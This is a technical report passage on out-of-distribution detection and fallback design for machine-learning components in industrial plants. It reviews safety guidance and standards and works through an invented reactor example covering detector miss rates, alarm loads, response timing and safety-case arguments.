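Adelard is much more cautious about input checks than the space engineers are. Its report concludes that, for now, engineers should not rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. A detector derived from the training data has the same gaps as those data, and detection methods assume that the training data match what the component will meet in operation. Some methods also make the model's ordinary predictions less accurate. Adelard recommends making the model more robust and thoroughly studying the consequences of unfamiliar inputs in the hazard analysis.

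This objection is strongest for inputs such as photographs, where nobody can write a simple rule for acceptable lighting. It is weaker for a tank with two flow meters, where engineers can use a mass balance that needs no training data.

CISA, by contrast, expects that as operators' procedures mature, they can shift software safety thresholds from fixed set points to anomaly detection for more sophisticated faults. The two positions are compatible if the anomaly detector supplements the fixed limits. Replacing the limits would make the plant depend on the kind of detector that Adelard advises against relying on.

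Another weakness of health monitors is that they are part of the learned component or depend on its outputs. Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. In the simulated reactor accidents, many correct predictions received low confidence scores, which supports this warning.

### Whether a conventional fallback exists

Adelard considers a conventional backup unlikely in most cases, because a plant that had a conventional system able to do the same job would use it. Without such a backup, the component would usually hand over to a person. ECSS instead assumes that a conventional algorithm exists but is less precise.

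The cooling systems that Luo and colleagues studied could return to a rule-based controller, while the column at Yokkaichi depended on an operator. The type of fallback affects the outlier mechanism, because a plant can tolerate many more false alarms when each one wastes a little energy than when each one needs an operator's immediate attention.

Engineers can also restrict the component to conditions they can check, or even to inputs they have tested. Adelard points out that this gives up much of the benefit, since companies often choose machine learning for its ability to handle new cases. But the loss may be small in a plant that spends most of its time in a few well-known states.

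When a component's outputs are simple, engineers may be able to show that all of them are safe, for example by fitting a mechanical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. The component can then fail without causing an accident. Adelard adds that the same would be true of a random number generator, so the plant owner still has to show that the learned component is better than the alternatives. UK plants must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and an output limit alone does not prove that they have done so.

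### More work for the safety system

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) as guidance for engineers who work on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system acting correctly. The guidance lists an input outside the training data among the failure modes to consider in a hazard analysis. The IET expects many systems to need a deterministic layer of rules to keep the AI component's behaviour within safe limits.

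IET also notes that a learned component outside the safety system can increase risk by making that system act more often. Suppose an interlock fails 1 in every 100 times it has to act. If it has to act once every ten years under conventional control, the expected frequency of an accident is once in 1,000 years. If it has to act once a year under a learned controller, the expected frequency rises to once in 100 years, even though the interlock is as reliable as before.

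Engineers need to count how often the learned component causes the interlock to act. An outlier mechanism could reduce this number by returning control to the conventional controller early. If the mechanism shuts the plant down at every false alarm, it adds the risks of many extra start-ups.

### Operating states for ships and offshore units

*Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is a guidance note from the classification society Bureau Veritas, a company that assesses ships and offshore structures against technical rules. The note does not cover cybersecurity or the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger one, where many of the problems in industrial control arise.

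Its main contribution to outlier handling is a set of four operating states:

- In the normal state, the system works as intended within its specified conditions.
- In the degraded state, a fault or the environment impairs it, but it can continue without immediate risk. It may switch to a simpler model.
- In the fall-back state, it has left its permitted conditions, and safeguards such as manual control have brought the risk to a minimum.
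- In the contingency state, those safeguards have failed, and emergency procedures such as a shutdown begin.

A factory could use the same scheme for a soft sensor. If one of three thermometers failed, the system might enter the degraded state, in which the controller moves the valves more slowly. If all three failed, it would enter the fall-back state. This is more flexible than a single switch between using and rejecting the component, but each transition needs its own threshold and test.

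Bureau Veritas recommends testing the system in all four states and under both expected and unexpected conditions. Operators should also be able to halt, shut down or override it at any time. In an illustrative validation report, the override has to respond within one second, and the slowest response takes 0.95 seconds. Neither figure includes the time an operator or detector takes to recognise that an override is necessary.

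Bureau Veritas advises developers to prepare operating data in the same way as training data, as far as practicable. This is right for units and scaling, because a model trained on degrees Celsius cannot use Fahrenheit readings. But deleting outliers or filling gaps with estimates can hide a real upset, as ANNODE's substitutes can, so developers should keep these steps separate from those that only convert a reading.

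### The international functional-safety documents

Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. Industry-specific standards apply its principles, but the IET reports that they do not address AI-generated solutions and have deterred the use of AI in the past.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, begins to fill this gap. According to IET, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second of these is the closest to an external safety mechanism. The report also classifies applications by how directly the AI can affect safety and by how far engineers can justify the technology using established safety principles. A learned controller behind an independent interlock therefore needs a different justification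 from a learned component that decides when the interlock acts.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to turn that report into preliminary requirements. ISO and IEC approved its development in September 2023, and in 2024 the IET gave 2026 as the planned year of publication. Adelard's March 2026 overview of international standards lists TR 5469 but not TS 22440. A plant owner who wants to cite TS 22440 in a contract should first check its current stage with ISO, because requirements in a draft can still change.

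### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Unlike these guidelines, the EU's AI Act (2024) is binding. Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against corrupted training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail.

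The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes safety components of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an assessment by an independent body. A learned component whose failure at a waterworks could endanger people may therefore be high-risk. Refineries are not listed as such, so a refinery's owner has to examine what each component does and which equipment it belongs to.

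The EU has postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products.

### Figures the operator has to supply

Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but it sets no minimum detection rate for outlier inputs. CISA's guidance, ECSS's description of the safety cage, Adelard's discussion of automated supervision and IET's advice on safeguarding don't set one either. These documents cover very different systems, so a single figure would make little sense. A miss rate of 5% might be acceptable for a maintenance forecast but far too high for a component that controls a reactor.

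A Bureau Veritas note comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. In its example, a model must be at least 80% accurate on inputs outside the training distribution. The model scores 82% on average and 76% at worst, and the note calls scores above 80% acceptable. The 80% figure illustrates how to fill in a report and is not a requirement. It also applies to the model's accuracy, not to whether a detector recognises the inputs as unfamiliar.

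The operator needs to know the detector's miss rate for outlier inputs that lead to harmful outputs, as well as its overall miss rate. A model that is 82% accurate on 100 outlier inputs gives 18 wrong outputs. If a detector catches 90% of the outlier inputs, and is equally likely to catch one whether or not the model gets it right, it would let through about two of the 18. If it mostly catches inputs that the model handles correctly, it could let through as many as ten.

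ECSS states that the design of the cage must be based on the reaction time a failure allows, but the operator has to work out that time for each hazard. The calculation has to include the detector's delay, the time taken to switch to the fallback and the time the fallback needs to bring the process under control.

If a supplier provides the learned component, the operator can put these figures into the contract. CISA advises buyers to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products, and to specify when the operator can disable them. A buyer could add a maximum miss rate for named sensor faults, a maximum number of false alarms per month and a maximum time to hand over control. These terms are useful only if both sides agree on the test data, because a supplier could meet almost any miss rate on a set of obvious faults.

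## How to check before deployment that an outlier mechanism will work

Before an operator writes a maximum miss rate or handover time into a contract, engineers should find out whether any mechanism could meet it at that plant. They can do so by answering six questions:

1. Can the available signals reveal the outlier inputs that matter?
2. Are there enough test cases to support the required miss rate?
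3. Can the operators cope with the alarms?
4. Is there time to act?
5. Is the fallback safe, and can it work without the bad sensor?
6. Can someone maintain the mechanism as the plant changes?

This list combines requirements from guidance for plants, spacecraft and nuclear sites with problems that researchers encountered in tests. The answers affect one another. For example, a change that reduces false alarms may leave no time to act.

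This section uses an invented plant as its example. A stirred reactor runs at 90 °C, and cooling water in a jacket carries away the 600 kW of heat that the reaction releases. A learned component sets the cooling-water valve. If a thermometer reads at least 5 °C too low, the component closes the valve too far, and the reactor becomes dangerous 60 seconds after the fault, an interval called the process safety time. An independent interlock with its own thermometer should stop the feed before then, but it fails once in every 100 times it has to act.

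### What the signals can reveal

At first the component has only one reactor thermometer. Engineers can check it with a heat balance, since the heat passing through the reactor wall should be

Q = U (T_r − T_w)

where T_r is the reactor temperature, T_w is the average water temperature of 30 °C, and U is 10 kW per degree. At 90 °C this gives 600 kW. The software compares the result with the heat the water carries away, which it calculates from the water's flow and temperature rise.

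Suppose errors in the water measurements can cause a mismatch of up to 37 kW, and deposits or cleaning can change U by 10%, which can add another 60 kW. The rule then has to accept a mismatch of 97 kW, equivalent to an error of 9.7 °C in the reactor temperature. It can therefore miss harmful errors between 5 and 9.7 °C.

A learned detector with the same inputs could not reliably detect this error either, because a thermometer that reads 5 °C low gives the same set of readings as a correct thermometer on a reactor at 85 °C whose wall conducts heat 9% better, for example after cleaning. A second thermometer makes the error detectable. If each is accurate to 1 °C when working, a limit of 3 °C on their difference catches every error of 5 °C or more, provided that only one of them is faulty.

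Even two thermometers cannot reveal that a new catalyst has made the reaction more sensitive to temperature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term "feature gap" for an important difference that barely shows in the measured data. Operators can suspend the machine-learning component after the catalyst changes, as they can when a nuclear reactor receives new fuel.

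### How many tests a miss rate needs

The acceptable rate of missed outliers depends on what else protects the plant. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) breaks down a safety target for the whole system into targets for its parts, using a hazard and operability study and a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

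Suppose the reactor has two harmful thermometer faults a year, and its owner accepts one accident from this cause in 1,000 years. With a miss rate of 5%, the expected frequency is

2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

so 5% is just acceptable. The multiplication assumes that the interlock fails independently of the detector.

Engineers then have to show that the miss rate is below 5%. The calculation is the same as for testing a SIL 1 function. A detector that misses a share m of outliers passes n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, 59 tests without a miss support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1%, which is also the limit for SIL 2, takes 299 tests without a miss.

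If the detector misses one outlier, the number of test cases required rises from 59 to 93. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing 59 tests without a miss, so engineers should plan for more than the minimum. If they adjust the detector after a miss, they need new cases, because the adjusted detector may merely fit the old ones.

These figures apply only to the types of outlier in the sample, in the same proportions. Suppose the 59 tests consist of 40 sudden jumps, 15 frozen readings and 4 slow drifts. A detector that catches every jump and frozen reading but misses 53% of drifts still has a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests. If half of the plant's real faults are drifts, it would miss more than a quarter of all faults. Dong and colleagues therefore include in their assessment how often each kind of input occurs in use (the operational profile). The safer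 plan for the reactor is 59 tests of each type, or 177 in total, although these would still provide no evidence about a type that nobody thought of.

At two harmful faults a year, five years of maintenance records contain only ten real cases, so engineers have to create most of the other test cases artificially. Hodge and colleagues mention the same difficulty in autonomous systems, where collecting outliers can be expensive or dangerous. They also warn that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which outliers the testers choose, and that detection accuracy is not the same as safety. An accurate detector can still be unsafe if one of its rare misses causes an accident, and some of the unfamiliar inputs it catches may be harmless. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors for an aircraft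 landing system using safety-oriented measures. For the reactor, a suitable measure would be the share of dangerous valve movements that the mechanism prevents.

### Why no detector catches every outlier

Each type of outlier needs its own test, because no training method can guarantee a detector that catches every type if it learns from acceptable data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues proved this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). "Out-of-distribution" is the usual machine-learning term for inputs that do not come from the distribution behind the training data.

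The proof considers a set of possible situations, each with one distribution of acceptable inputs and one of outliers. The training method sees n acceptable inputs and no outliers. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if a single method A works in every situation in the set:

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here S is the training data, A(S) is the resulting detector, R is a detector's expected loss, and inf R(h) is the lowest expected loss that the available detectors can approach. With enough data, the expected loss of A(S) must come as close as desired to that lowest loss, at a rate that holds for all the situations.

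If outliers make up a share α of the inputs and every error counts equally, the loss is

R = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate

Fang and colleagues showed that learnability requires the lowest achievable R to equal (1 − α) times the lowest achievable false alarm rate plus α times the lowest achievable miss rate. A detector that flags nothing has no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses. If both are available, the two lowest rates are zero, so the condition holds only if some available detectors come arbitrarily close to making no errors of either kind.

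No detector can perfectly separate acceptable readings from false ones by value alone if their ranges overlap. Suppose acceptable temperatures are spread evenly from 90 to 110 °C, and false readings evenly from 100 to 120 °C. A detector that flags everything above 100 °C has a false alarm rate of 50%, while one that flags only readings above 110 °C has a miss rate of 50%. The better choice depends on how common false readings are, which can't be estimated from the training data because they contain no false readings.

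From this condition follows the main theorem: detection is not learnable over the set of all possible situations, for any family of detectors that can give both answers. Excluding overlap does not generally help. Detection remains unlearnable over all situations without overlap if three conditions hold:

- The family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can sort in every possible way.
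- For every input, at least one detector in the family flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

For ordinary fully connected neural networks, outlier detection over all these situations is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet that condition, but ten 12-bit sensors have about 10³⁶ combinations of values, far too many for a training set to cover.

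The problem remains when a detector scores inputs without a fixed threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen acceptable input as more familiar than a randomly chosen outlier.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get better results from stronger assumptions. If every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from all possible acceptable inputs, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training record and never miss an outlier. If the acceptable region also has a known maximum size, each desired accuracy can be reached with a fixed number of records.

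The number of records needed to cover all acceptable inputs can be very large. Suppose the acceptable values of each input span a range 20 times as wide as the detector's distance threshold, τ, and the detector measures distance by the largest difference in any one input. Each record then covers a tenth of each input's range, so one input needs at least 10 records and ten inputs that vary freely need at least 10¹⁰. Collecting that many at one record every ten seconds would take about 3,200 years. Real readings move together and fill much less of the space, so a plant may need far fewer records, but engineers have to check this for their own data.

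A detector may still perform well on a named list of faults in one plant, despite the theorems. Engineers also have information that the theorems exclude, such as heat balances and records of past faults. Conformal p-values are compatible with the theorems because they limit false alarms, not misses. But a supplier who promises to detect any anomaly is claiming more than training on normal data can guarantee. The buyer should ask which outliers the detector covers and how far they must lie from acceptable readings.

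### Alarms and consecutive flags

Suppose the supplier's detector checks the reactor's readings once a minute with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It will raise about 526 false alarms a year. The plant also has 20 brief outliers a year from electrical interference, each lasting one reading, and the detector catches 95% of them. Only 19 of the year's 545 alarms, or about 3.5%, are then true, and operators will probably start to dismiss alarms.

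Many systems wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm. If false flags were independent and each had a probability of 0.001, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, and a detector that checks one reading per minute would raise a false alarm about once in 1,900 years.

But successive readings resemble each other. A change in production can make acceptable readings look unusual for several minutes. If the reading after a false flag has a 50% chance of being a false flag too, the 526 flags form about 263 runs, and a quarter of those runs reach three flags. The plant still has about 66 false alarms a year, an eightfold reduction instead of a millionfold one. Engineers can measure this dependence by applying the detector to records of normal operation and counting the flags in each run.

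Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a similar example, in which a self-driving car decides whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several camera frames. If a model is right on 70% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right about 84% of the time. But the extra frames don't help if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five.

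A detector that waits for three flags also misses all 20 brief outliers. This does little harm if the component can move the valve only slightly in response to one reading. If a single false reading can close the valve, the plant also needs a safeguard that acts immediately, such as a limit on how fast the valve can close.

### Fitting the response into 60 seconds

Checking once a minute is too slow for this reactor, because if the thermometer fails just after a check, almost the whole process safety time passes before the next one. The engineers therefore have the detector read the sensors every 10 seconds. Switching to the fallback takes another 15 seconds.

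Counting from the first bad reading, the third consecutive reading arrives after 20 seconds and the sixth after 50:

- With three flags, the switch is complete after 20 + 15 = 35 seconds, so it passes.
- With six flags, it is complete after 50 + 15 = 65 seconds, so it fails.

The remaining 25 seconds in the three-flag design must cover a delay of up to 10 seconds between the start of the fault and the first bad reading, plus the time the cooling water needs to take effect. If the water takes 10 seconds, the total is 55 seconds and the design still passes. If it takes 20 seconds, the total is 65 seconds, which is too long, so the detector can wait for only two flags.

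The calculation has to use the longest switching time, not the average. Hawkins and colleagues point out that fetching sensor data over external networks can delay a learned component's output unacceptably. The same delay would slow the detector.

Faster readings also increase the alarm load. At one reading every 10 seconds, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 3,154 false flags a year. If half of them are followed by another false flag, the three-flag rule leaves about 394 false alarms a year, more than one a day. Each flag probably depends more strongly on the previous one at this interval, because less changes in 10 seconds than in a minute. If 90% of false flags are followed by another, the flags form fewer runs, but most runs reach three flags, and about 255 false alarms a year remain.

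A two-step response can help. After the first flag, the software stops the component from closing the valve further, which does little harm if the flag is false. After the third flag, the software hands control to the fallback.

### A fallback with the wrong thermometer

The reactor's fallback is a conventional temperature controller. In the original design, it used the same thermometer as the learned component, so one thermometer fault would have given both a wrong reading. Connecting the fallback to the second thermometer seems to solve this.

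The detector raises an alarm when the two thermometers disagree, but it cannot identify which one is wrong. If both fail equally often, half of the handovers that follow a thermometer fault transfer control from a component with a correct reading to a controller with a false one. The heat balance can identify the faulty thermometer when the error is large, but may not be able to when the error is between 5 and 9.7 °C.

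Engineers could instead use a fallback that opens the cooling valve fully, which needs no thermometer but is safe only if the plant also stops the feed. Otherwise, the reactor can become too cold and accumulate unreacted material, which may react violently when the temperature rises again. Stopping production 255 or more times a year because of false alarms would be unacceptable.

A third thermometer is the better solution here, because the fallback can then use the middle of the three readings, which stays reasonable when any one instrument fails. The engineers must still install the thermometers so that one layer of deposits or one damaged cable cannot affect two of them.

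### Upkeep after deployment

Deposits on the reactor wall, a replacement thermometer with a slower response or a new product can change what counts as an acceptable reading. Hodge and colleagues point out that such changes may require engineers to retrain the learned component and its detector and revise the safety argument. A plant that updates the component four times a year would have to repeat the 177 tests each time. It could not carry out 708 live tests a year, but software can run each set of 177 overnight if the cases are recorded readings.

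The test cases also become less useful with repeated use, because developers who see which ones the detector missed will improve it on those. Somebody outside the development team therefore has to keep the cases secret and add new ones.

Routine monitoring cannot replace these tests. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically show only whether the system has violated a constraint, and don't quantify confidence in its failure probability. A year without an alarm could mean that no thermometer failed or that the detector missed every fault. The plant needs a named person who compares the detector's log with the maintenance records, investigates changes in the number of alarms and has the authority to suspend the component.

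### A sequence of five tests

Engineers can arrange the tests so that the cheapest ones eliminate bad designs first:

| Test | What it can disprove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of plant records | The claimed false alarm rate, and detection of past faults | How the plant reacts to the mechanism |
| Injected faults | Detection of each listed fault at a given size | Faults that nobody listed |
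| Simulation | The timing, the handover and the safety of the fallback | Differences between simulator and plant |
| Running without control authority | The alarm load with today's sensors and network | States that the component's own actions would create |
| Limited operation | The handover in practice and the operators' ability to cope | Rare faults and conditions outside the limits |

Engineers need to run the replay on records that they did not use to set the detector's thresholds. A year of readings at 10-second intervals includes start-ups, product changes, and hot and cold weather. If the replay produces 3,000 alarms where the supplier promised 100, engineers can stop the project before anyone builds a simulator.

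Engineers should vary the size of injected faults in units that plant staff understand. Hawkins and colleagues suggest varying the blur caused by dirt on a camera lens to find out how much a model can tolerate. For the reactor, engineers can lower the recorded temperature in steps of 1 °C. A detector that catches a 4 °C error may still miss a 5 °C one. For example, a learned detector may accept a false reading of 85 °C if another product normally runs at that temperature. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a model that predicts stopping distances. It works safely at all but three of the evenly spaced test values, and the testers may have to collect more data around those three.

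A recorded temperature does not change when the component closes the valve, so engineers need a simulation to test what happens next. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that the simulator represents the real operating environment and warn that wear and sensor noise are very difficult to simulate. Connecting the plant's real control computer to the simulated reactor partly solves this problem, because engineers can then measure the actual switching time.

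In the fourth test, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, the component and detector receive live readings while the existing controller runs the plant. This tests the alarm load well but gives weak evidence about missed faults. The reactor would average one harmful thermometer fault every six months, so a three-month test may include none. If one occurs and the detector misses it, the detector's log will not show it.

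Limited operation gives the component real control under extra restrictions, for example with one product, only by day and within a narrow range of valve positions. An operator practises taking over. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar medical example, a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians make every diagnosis and can override the system. This is safer than limited operation, but the system only advises, so the trial does not test an automatic handover.

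### Turning the results into a safety argument with AMLAS

The owner still has to explain why these results are sufficient. Safety engineers call this explanation a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS, a method by Hawkins and colleagues for building safety cases, divides the work into six stages, from defining the component's role in the system's safety to deploying it. Each stage has a diagram of claims that engineers fill in with their own evidence.

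The outlier mechanism belongs mainly in the last stage. Engineers first predict erroneous inputs and outputs and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". For the reactor, the log would include jumps, frozen readings, drifts and changes of catalyst. They then have to support several claims:

- The system monitors these behaviours well enough to identify any that could violate a safety requirement. The replay and the injected faults are the main evidence.
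- The system's response is acceptable. This needs the timing calculation, the simulated handovers and the analysis of the three thermometers.
- Any simulation used as evidence represents the real system well enough.

Engineers also have to justify that the log is sufficiently complete. Passing 177 tests is not evidence of this, because the tests came from the same log. A hazard study and the maintenance records are better evidence, and an independent reviewer can look for missing outlier types. If nobody can justify the log's completeness, the claim about monitoring remains unsupported, however well the detector performed.

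AMLAS also requires the testers to be sufficiently independent of the developers, who must not have access to the verification data. It sets no miss rate, because the risk targets must come from the safety analysis of the whole system. It was written mainly for models trained once on labelled examples, so it only partly covers controllers that learn by trial and error. The argument includes the claim that the component remains safe during operation, but Hawkins and colleagues leave the details to other guidance.

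*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes an out-of-distribution detector. Unfamiliar inputs can trigger a response that keeps unreliable outputs from directly affecting the vehicle.

### When to reject the mechanism or narrow the component's role

Engineers should reject a mechanism as protection against a harmful outlier if the sensors cannot reveal that outlier in time and the plant cannot add a sensor that can. More training data will not fix this. They should also reject the mechanism if the fallback needs the faulty reading, or if the response takes too long even when the detector acts on the first flag. The independent interlock then has to provide the protection alone, and its failure rate has to be low enough without relying on the detector. For the reactor, two harmful faults a year, each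 with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, would mean one accident in 50 years, instead of one in 1,000 years with the detector.

A lack of test cases is a weaker reason for rejection, because engineers may be able to prevent that type of outlier instead. Hodge and colleagues report that when detection reveals poorly covered conditions, safety engineers refine the requirements or narrow the operating domain. For the reactor, this could mean using the component only with the established catalyst and only during steady production.

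A learned detector may also add too little to be worth its false alarms. Suppose it catches all 177 test faults, while the simple comparison of three thermometers catches 174 and misses only three harmless errors below 5 °C. The learned detector would then add hundreds of false alarms a year without making the plant safer, and the engineers should keep only the comparison.

If the component saves enough energy to be worth keeping, engineers can reduce its role. It might only recommend valve positions, if operators have time to check them. Or it might move the valve at most 10 percentage points from the position the conventional controller would choose using the middle temperature reading. With that limit, a wrong output heats the reactor more slowly. If this extends the process safety time from 60 seconds to five minutes, the six-flag design, which took 65 seconds, has ample time. The plant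 loses part of the savings, and the engineers have to repeat the alarm and timing calculations for the new limits.
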